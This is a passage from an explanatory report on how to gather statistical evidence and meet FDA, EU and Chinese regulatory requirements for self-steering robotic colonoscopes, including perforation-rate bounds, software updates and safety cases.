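Developers would need about 6,000 procedures (3 × 2,000) without a perforation to show with 95% confidence that a robot perforates fewer than one patient in 2,000. That is 120 trials the size of CARE 1. If one perforation occurred, they would need about 9,500 procedures in total.

The limit of one perforation in 2,000 procedures is close to the pooled human rate of 5.8 per 10,000, or about one in 1,700. A robot that matched the human rate would have only a 3% chance of completing 6,000 procedures without a perforation. At one perforation in 4,000, half the permitted rate, the chance would be 22%. A robot must be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. At one perforation in 20,000, the chance is 74%.

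Showing that a robot is below the Japanese rate for colonoscopies without treatment, 0.24 per 10,000, would take about 125,000 procedures without a perforation.

The human perforation rate is itself uncertain. *The risk of bleeding and perforation from sigmoidoscopy or colonoscopy* estimates 53 perforations per 100,000 people who have a colonoscopy after a stool test, with an interval from 26 to 105. A Swedish nationwide study, *Inflammatory Bowel Disease Is not Linked to a Higher Rate*, found 110 per 100,000 colonoscopies. A randomised trial needs no outside benchmark because it compares the robot with endoscopists treating similar patients, but it has to be even larger. It would need about 41,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate of 5.8 per 10,000.

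### Repeated runs are not separate patients

The rule of three requires independent cases. Developers can easily run a robot 6,000 times in a few phantoms or pig colons, but those runs are not independent, because runs in the same colon involve the same bends, stiffness and weak spots.

Suppose one colon in 20 is fragile and the robot perforates it in half of all runs, while it never perforates the others. The true perforation rate across many patients is 2.5%. Developers test the robot 100 times in each of six colons. There is a 74% chance that none of the six is fragile, in which case they will see 600 runs without a perforation. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.5%, one-fifth of the true rate. With one run in each of 600 different patients, the chance of seeing no perforations would be less than one in a million.

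The same problem affects success rates. Statisticians allow for it by calculating an effective number of runs:

effective runs = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Generation 4 succeeded in 37 of 42 runs through six pig windpipes, with seven runs in each. Results from the same windpipe may be alike, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different windpipes) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.5, a value assumed here for illustration, the 42 runs would carry as much information as 10.5 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the success rate would widen from 75–95% to 58–98%. Ng and colleagues correctly treat the six windpipes as the independent units and the seven attempts in each as repetitions.

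ACRS was tested on only one phantom in one layout. Another thousand runs in that setup would measure its success rate there very precisely, but they would not show how well it would work in a different colon.

People create clusters too. The trainees' 25 insertions came from only five trainees, and all 50 CARE 1 patients were treated at one centre.

### What a software update does to earlier results

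A trial without failures is evidence only about the version of the robot that was tested. Retraining the policy may change its commands in situations that did not arise during development or in earlier patients. An update can also introduce an error, as one did in the TruDi system. Automating ACRS's lens washer would probably make it more reliable but would also create new ways to fail, such as moving before the water has drained.

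Frequent updates can prevent developers from collecting enough evidence about any one version. If a group of hospitals does 6,000 procedures a year and the developer updates the policy every three months, each version is used in 1,500 procedures. Even if none of them causes a perforation, the results only support the claim that the perforation rate is below one in 500.

A similar question is whether trials of different Triton hardware and software versions can be combined. CARE 1 was registered for Triton 4.0, while Syfrah lists a later trial of Triton 1.5 with 40 patients at the same Polish centre. If that trial also has no adverse events, combining the two would lower the limit from 6% to 3.3%. But if the versions differ in ways that affect safety, the limit for Triton 1.5 would have to be based on its 40 patients alone, which gives 7.5%.

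Some evidence can remain valid after a policy update. Tests of a force cap still apply if the cap runs separately from the policy and hasn't changed. Developers can also replay old recordings to find images on which the new policy behaves differently, but the recordings contain only situations the old policy got into. Regulators have some say in how much retesting an update requires.

### Learning more from fewer procedures

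Several methods can provide useful evidence about rare injuries without tens of thousands of procedures, but each relies on an assumption to partly make up for the smaller number of patients.

Hard pushes are more common than perforations, so a small trial can measure them. Sixty-two robot runs and 12 expert runs were enough to show a clear difference between ACRS's average push and the expert's. Near misses can also show problems in successful runs. ACRS backed up about five times in an average unaided run, but 77 times in one of them. The Triton 1.5 trial will score damage to the bowel lining as well as count perforations.

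To estimate a perforation rate from near misses, developers have to know how often a near miss leads to a perforation. If one sustained push in 50 causes a perforation, a limit of one perforation in 2,000 procedures allows one such push in 40 procedures. A trial of 120 procedures with no sustained pushes would be enough to show that the robot meets this limit. But if one push in five causes a perforation, the same trial would show only that the perforation rate is at most one in 200 procedures. The ratio may also differ between the robot and the endoscopists who supplied the data, or between frail and healthy patients.

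**Deliberate stress tests.** Staged faults like those in the test protocol also reduce the number of runs needed. The overall risk is the sum, over all conditions, of:

chance of the condition × chance of injury when it occurs

If a condition affects 1% of patients, about 60 staged runs without an injury are enough to show that it contributes less than one injury in 2,000 patients. Gel covered the lens in 17% of ACRS's runs, so the same claim for gel would take about 1,000 staged runs. Staging reduces the number of runs most for rare conditions, but their frequency is also the hardest to measure. A total risk calculated this way leaves out any condition that the testers didn't think of, and a staged fault may be easier to handle than a real one.

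A small number of real runs can correct a success rate estimated in simulation. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run a policy many times in simulation and repeat a small random sample of the same situations on the real robot. They then subtract the average difference between the paired results from the simulated average. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of all simulated runs. In 50 paired runs, it succeeds 46 times in simulation and 40 times in reality, a difference of 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 83%.

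In tests on object-handling policies, using paired physical runs to correct simulator results reduced the number of physical runs needed by 20 to 25%, but it gave no benefit when the simulator was too unrealistic. The situations tested must also be a representative sample of those the robot will meet. The method helps little with perforations, because 50 paired runs without a perforation leave the correction uncertain by several percentage points.

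Developers can simulate dangerous anatomy more often than it occurs and give those runs less weight. If severe narrowing affects 1% of patients but appears in half of the simulated runs, each injury in those runs counts as one-fiftieth of an injury. If narrowing affects 3% of patients, the estimated risk from it will be a third of the true risk. Weighting also cannot correct for a simulator in which the bowel wall never tears.

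Bayesian methods start with a range of plausible rates, called a prior, and update it with each new result. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely. Applied to CARE 1's adverse events, that prior gives an upper limit of 5.7% on their rate, almost the same as the rule of three does. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when no events have occurred, analysts should use a prior that includes what they already know.

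Suppose an earlier robot had completed 2,000 procedures without a perforation. If those procedures count fully, adding 50 perforation-free procedures with a new robot gives a limit on the perforation rate of about one in 700. If each earlier procedure counts as only a tenth of a new one, because the robots differ, the limit is about one in 84. The first figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the old robot's record applies to the new one, since the 50 new procedures hardly change it.

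A developer can stage the release, starting with a few hospitals and expanding only if the injury rate stays low. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty about some generative-AI devices at authorisation in return for strong monitoring afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A staged release can eventually cover the thousands of procedures that a trial can't, but the early patients bear the extra risk and should know that they do.

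Staged release works only if hospitals find and report injuries and the release is slow enough for the reports to arrive in time. Suppose a robot perforates one patient in 200 and hospitals use it 200 times a day. If the developer waits for 14-day follow-up before reviewing safety, the robot will have treated 2,800 patients and perforated about 14 of them before the first review. At ten procedures a day, it would have perforated about one.

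## What regulators and standards require

A manufacturer must satisfy a regulator long before anyone has recorded enough procedures to measure a perforation rate. What it must submit depends on the country and on how much the device does by itself. One hypothetical example is a colonoscope that automates only insertion. It advances itself from the rectum to the caecum while a clinician watches and can stop it. The clinician then looks for polyps during withdrawal and removes them by hand.

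### Routes to market in the United States

The FDA sorts medical devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). All device makers must follow general controls, such as registering the product and reporting injuries. Class II devices may also have special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as a particular test or warning label. The descriptions of the routes below draw on the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) and Agler's presentation.

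| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Usually Class II, with a similar device already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to that device, called the predicate |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, but no predicate | That general and special controls can keep the device safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence |

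An ordinary colonoscope is in Class II, so the maker of a self-steering one would probably prefer a 510(k), which often needs no clinical trial. But a device isn't substantially equivalent to an existing one if its technology raises different questions of safety. A self-steering colonoscope raises the question of what it does when it mistakes a fold for the lumen. Agler warns that adding autonomy may change a device's class, and that a Class II device may then need premarket approval.

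De Novo seems the most likely route if the maker can show that force limits, speed limits and supervision keep the risk moderate. Premarket approval is more likely if the patient's safety depends mainly on the control policy acting correctly. A successful De Novo request creates a predicate, so the first self-steering colonoscope to take that route would largely determine the tests its competitors have to pass. A maker can ask the FDA about the route and the tests before applying, and Agler gives 70 days as the usual time for written feedback.

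### Matching tests to risks

Agler lists the risks that autonomy can introduce and, separately, the ways to reduce them: human factors tests (which study how people use the device), bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, precision and accuracy tests, and algorithm validation. The table is one way to match the risks with these measures for the colonoscope.

| Risk | On the colonoscope | Suitable test |
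|---|---|---|
| An error takes effect before anyone can stop it | The tip lunges forward | Bench test that injects bad commands and measures peak force |
| The machine fails to adapt | Surgical scars have fixed the bowel in a sharp bend | Unfamiliar phantoms and excised tissue, then a clinical study |
| The clinician defers to the machine | The robot keeps pushing and nobody objects | Human factors test with staged faults |
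| The clinician loses track of the situation | The clinician takes over without knowing about a loop | Timed takeovers at unexpected moments |
| The clinician distrusts the machine | The clinician interrupts safe movements or turns the robot off | Human factors test, then records of actual use |

### Products the FDA has already cleared

Moon Surgical's Maestro is a useful precedent because its software uses machine learning to move a camera inside the body. Its two motorised arms hold instruments and a laparoscope, a rigid camera that surgeons insert through a small cut in the abdomen. In a June 2024 letter, the FDA put Maestro in Class I, under the regulation for operating tables. In March 2025, the FDA cleared Maestro in Class II, under the regulation for endoscopes, with a new feature called ScoPilot that moves the camera to follow the tip of an instrument the surgeon has chosen. The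 FDA did not explain the change of class in either letter, so the added autonomy may or may not be the reason.

Moon used the 510(k) route, with two predicates: an earlier Maestro and the Autolap, a camera holder that already followed a surgeon's instrument using conventional image processing. ScoPilot finds the instrument with a machine-learning model that doesn't change after training. The FDA accepted the new system as substantially equivalent to its predicates, so using machine learning does not by itself rule out a 510(k).

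Moon's tests covered delay, malformed video, the emergency stop, and the accuracy of camera movement and instrument tracking. The tracking had to reach a preset target score on separate videos, which included instrument brands absent from the training data. Moon compared the lower end of the 95% confidence interval with the target, rather than the average. This rule is sensible because a small test set gives a wide interval, which makes the target harder to reach. The public summary doesn't give the target or the number of videos. It lists human factors and cadaver tests, but no trial in patients.

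The colonoscope's maker couldn't simply copy this package. A surgeon using ScoPilot will quickly notice if the camera drifts, and the camera doesn't have to push through tissue to move. Maestro's response to a fault would also be wrong for a colonoscope, because its brakes lock the arms, whereas a colonoscope's drive has to release the shaft.

Some cleared robots act on tissue. Lee and colleagues classified three of 49 robots as level 3: one mills bone, one positions a guide for prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles. They classified another four as level 2. With all seven, the surgeon reviews the automated action or plan and decides whether the robot should carry it out. The same check isn't possible with a colonoscope because the route through a collapsed, moving bowel becomes visible only as the scope advances.

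Of the 49 robots, 44 took the 510(k) route and five took De Novo. Only 19 had clinical test data: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1. The more autonomous robots were more likely to have clinical data, but only seven were above level 1, too few to establish a pattern. Lee and colleagues also warn of "predicate creep", in which small differences between each new device and its predicate add up to a large difference from the original.

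Their search ended in December 2023, before the FDA cleared ScoPilot or AI navigation for the Ion bronchoscope. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still relies on their count. It also cites an earlier review that found no human trials of surgical robots controlled by reinforcement learning.

### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer that retrains its control policy normally needs a new FDA submission if the change could significantly affect safety. If the FDA has approved a predetermined change control plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release updates covered by the plan without a new submission.

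The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, Congress wrote them into law in 2022, and the agency published its final, nonbinding guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in August 2025. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues write in a draft white paper, *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, that a plan must describe the changes, specify how the maker will test them and what counts as a pass, and assess their benefits and risks.

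Moon has such a plan for ScoPilot, which the FDA cleared in June 2025. The plan lets the company retrain the model on new data to track known instrument types more accurately and recognise more brands. The company may also add one new type, the cautery hook. Each update must pass the same tests as the original, with equivalent performance targets. Users receive a release note and a new manual, and a Moon employee installs the software. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety needs a new 510(k).

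A similar plan for the colonoscope could let the maker use more images of poorly cleaned bowels to retrain the network that finds the lumen. The plan shouldn't cover raising the force limit or operating without a clinician in the room, because either would change the basis on which the FDA judged the risk.

Retraining the whole policy is harder to approve in advance. Moon can check an update on recorded videos because its model finds instruments in images, but recordings can't show how well a new policy would steer. The plan would need closed-loop tests in phantoms and excised tissue, with fresh specimens for each update. If the maker reused specimens, it would gradually tune the policy to the test.

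A policy that keeps learning in the hospital would be an "unlocked" model. In November 2024, the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) stated that the agency had not yet authorised any device with such a model.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

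The paper places each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four steps: providing information that doesn't direct anyone, providing information that directs an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second axis is how much harm an error could do, from limited to severe. In an example that the consultancy Innolitics takes from the paper, software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection poses less risk than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

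On the grid, the colonoscope would be placed under supervised action, with severe potential harm. That placement wouldn't determine its route to market, because the FDA hasn't explained how the grid relates to device Classes I to III, as Covington notes.

Lenz compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, reasoning that less oversight makes harm more likely. The comparison is only approximate, because two supervised colonoscopes would occupy the same place on the grid even if only one had a force limit that made it less likely to perforate the bowel.

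#### Would it cover a vision-language-action model?

*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA paper's definition of generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to generate "derived synthetic content", such as images, video, text or other digital content. In its 2024 document, the FDA used "GenAI-enabled device" to mean a device in which such a model is integral to the output or functionality.

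EndoVLA would probably meet the definition, because a general vision-language model produces its actions. EndoWAM uses a video-prediction model to produce motor commands, and it is unclear whether those count as "content". The networks in ACRS only classify images and choose among set movements, so they would almost certainly fall outside the definition. All three could push a scope into the bowel wall, so the definition is a poor guide to which policies need the closest review.

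The proposed tests also suit chatbots better than robots. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements, including knowledge of drug interactions, clear communication and resistance to manipulative prompts. None covers contact force or the delay between image and movement. One element, for systems that carry out several steps by themselves, calls for a human checkpoint before any irreversible action. Such a checkpoint is hard to place before a perforation, which can result from a long series of ordinary pushes that nobody would check individually. The maker could instead require the clinician's approval before each sharp bend.

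Other ideas apply better to autonomous endoscopy. The FDA suggests "shadow deployment", in which the software runs during real care without affecting it. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency also asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would get without it. Such a comparison would help the case for a robot in a clinic that has no endoscopist.

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI device. The Congressional Research Service found none as of June 2026, while Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and which uses a language model for a narrow function. Innolitics describes UpDoc as conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, which may explain the disagreement. UpDoc sets no precedent for a model that moves an instrument.

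### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. A motorised, self-advancing colonoscope would almost certainly be above Class I, so a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess devices) would have to review the maker's technical file and quality system before sale. The maker would also have to evaluate the clinical evidence and keep collecting safety data after the product went on sale.

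The AI Act adds a second set of requirements. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs this kind of outside assessment. The law firm Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that realistic ways for a system to fail can also make it high-risk, so the maker can't avoid the label by describing the steering software as a convenience. Steering software that can drive the tip into the bowel wall would clearly qualify.

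High-risk systems need risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy. Makers of medical devices go through one combined assessment under both laws.

These requirements don't apply to medical devices yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendment moved the start date for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation). A maker selling the colonoscope in December 2026 would have to meet the MDR in full, but not the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

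The delay was meant partly to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment only postponed the requirements and left excessive demands in place. The MDR may also change. The European Commission proposed a reform in December 2025, and Parliament's public health committee has approved a revised version, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but it is not yet law.

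### China

China also sorts medical devices into three risk classes. The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) reviews imported Class II and III devices and all domestic Class III devices, while provincial authorities handle domestic Class II devices. A robot that steers itself inside the body would probably be in Class III, which requires the maker to submit test reports and a clinical evaluation. Innovative devices can get a faster review through the "Green Pathway". BioWorld reports that a navigation robot for heart procedures has entered it. Research in Shanghai or Hong Kong can support an application, but successful tests in phantoms and pigs don't replace the clinical evaluation.

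### What the standards cover

Standards give makers an accepted way to show that they have met a legal requirement. Four are especially relevant to the colonoscope.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open for a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Finding hazards, estimating and reducing risks, and checking them after sale | How much risk is acceptable |
| IEC 62304 | Planning, writing, testing and changing medical software | How to show that a trained network chooses safe movements |
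| IEC 80601-2-77 | Basic safety and essential functions of surgical robots | How to test decisions made from unfamiliar images |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Describing how autonomous a medical device is | How reliable each level of autonomy must be |

IEC 62304 grades software by the worst injury it could contribute to. The colonoscope's steering software would be in Class C, the strictest, because a perforation can kill. The standard works well for conventional code, where a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A learned policy's behaviour comes mostly from its training data, so it can steer the colonoscope into a fold even if the code has no bugs.

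IEC 80601-2-77 is written for robots that handle surgical instruments. The maker of a purely diagnostic scope would also have to consider IEC 60601-2-18, which covers endoscopic equipment.

IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report, so it gives guidance rather than requirements. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that the report describes autonomy through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The colonoscope would do the first three itself and share the monitoring with the clinician. This description is more informative than a single autonomy level because it shows which functions still involve the human. Lee and colleagues criticise the report for concentrating on technical measures and leaving out how people and robots work together.

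None of the four gives a maximum rate of dangerous commands, a minimum number of unfamiliar organs for testing, a set of image faults the policy must survive, or a limit on end-to-end delay. The manufacturer has to choose and justify these. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the same standards and release robots with very different perforation rates.

### A short safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a device is safe enough for a stated use. It divides one main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery, recommends declaring, for every automated function, where it is meant to work, how it can fail, how it hands over control and who is accountable. For the colonoscope, the stated use might be insertion only, in adults with a clean bowel and no known narrowing, with a trained endoscopist at the bedside.

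The main claim is that the robot perforates the bowel in these patients no more often than the hospital's endoscopists do in purely visual examinations.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can't push dangerously hard | A separate controller limits force whatever the policy commands | Force tests in looped and narrow phantoms | The limit applies at the motor, not at the tip |
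| The policy rarely keeps pushing against the wall | It recognises contact and retreats | Closed-loop tests in unfamiliar phantoms, excised tissue and animals | Few independent organs, none of them from the patients most at risk |
| The robot stops when its images are old or useless | A watchdog and an image monitor run separately from the policy | Tests with frozen video, added delay and a dirty lens | Images that look normal but mislead |
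| The clinician can take over in time | An alarm sounds and the drive releases the shaft | Takeover tests with unexpected faults | Attention may fade after months without a fault |
| Updates don't weaken the other claims | Every update repeats the same tests | The change control plan and its results | The new policy may fail in situations the tests don't include |

These protections can fail together because the policy, the image monitor and the clinician all rely on the same camera. A film of mucus that makes the wall look like an open passage could mislead all three at once. If each missed one dangerous situation in 100 and their errors were independent, all three would miss the same one only once in a million times. With a shared camera, the rate could be close to one in 100. The force limit is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on the image.

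The weakest step in the case is the inference from the tests to the main claim. The tests measure forces and sustained pushes, but the claim is about perforations, which are too rare for a small trial to count. In a first application, the manufacturer could more honestly claim that the risk is low enough for a closely monitored release at a few hospitals.

### Are new rules needed?

People who think the existing rules suffice can point to their flexibility. The FDA can write special controls for a new type of device, demand a clinical trial or insist on premarket approval. Change control plans already cover many software updates. Lenz thinks the discussion paper's ideas about testing before sale fit within existing processes, and that its new terms essentially describe the verification and validation that manufacturers already do. Additional rules would also cost money, which would burden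 small companies most.

Guzman and colleagues think the rules are inadequate. They argue that surgical software guides irreversible actions and that there may be no time to correct a mistake. They also say that regulators often rely on technical scores that may be poor measures of patients' outcomes, and that the rules give too little guidance on detecting when performance declines after sale. They propose three tiers of risk, with randomised trials for the highest. But their middle tier includes semi-autonomous instruments under human oversight, and their top tier includes semi-autonomous surgical systems. The colonoscope fits both descriptions, so it's unclear whether their scheme would require a randomised trial for it.

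In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify what changes to its legal powers it needs to oversee AI devices. Congress has since required the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor these devices after sale, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The case for giving the FDA new powers is weaker before a device goes on sale than after. The FDA can already refuse a colonoscope whose maker hasn't tested it properly. It lacks an agreed set of tests and pass marks, but it could write these into the special controls for the first such device without a new law. Lenz similarly criticizes the discussion paper for not explaining how makers should derive their pass marks.

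Once a device is on sale, the FDA depends heavily on injury reports like those about TruDi, and it wasn't possible to establish from those reports whether the AI was at fault. A self-steering colonoscope could record every takeover, force peak and sustained push, and those records would reveal a dangerous update much sooner than a count of perforations. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new powers to carry out some of its ideas for monitoring devices after sale. It might need such powers to require that these records be shared.
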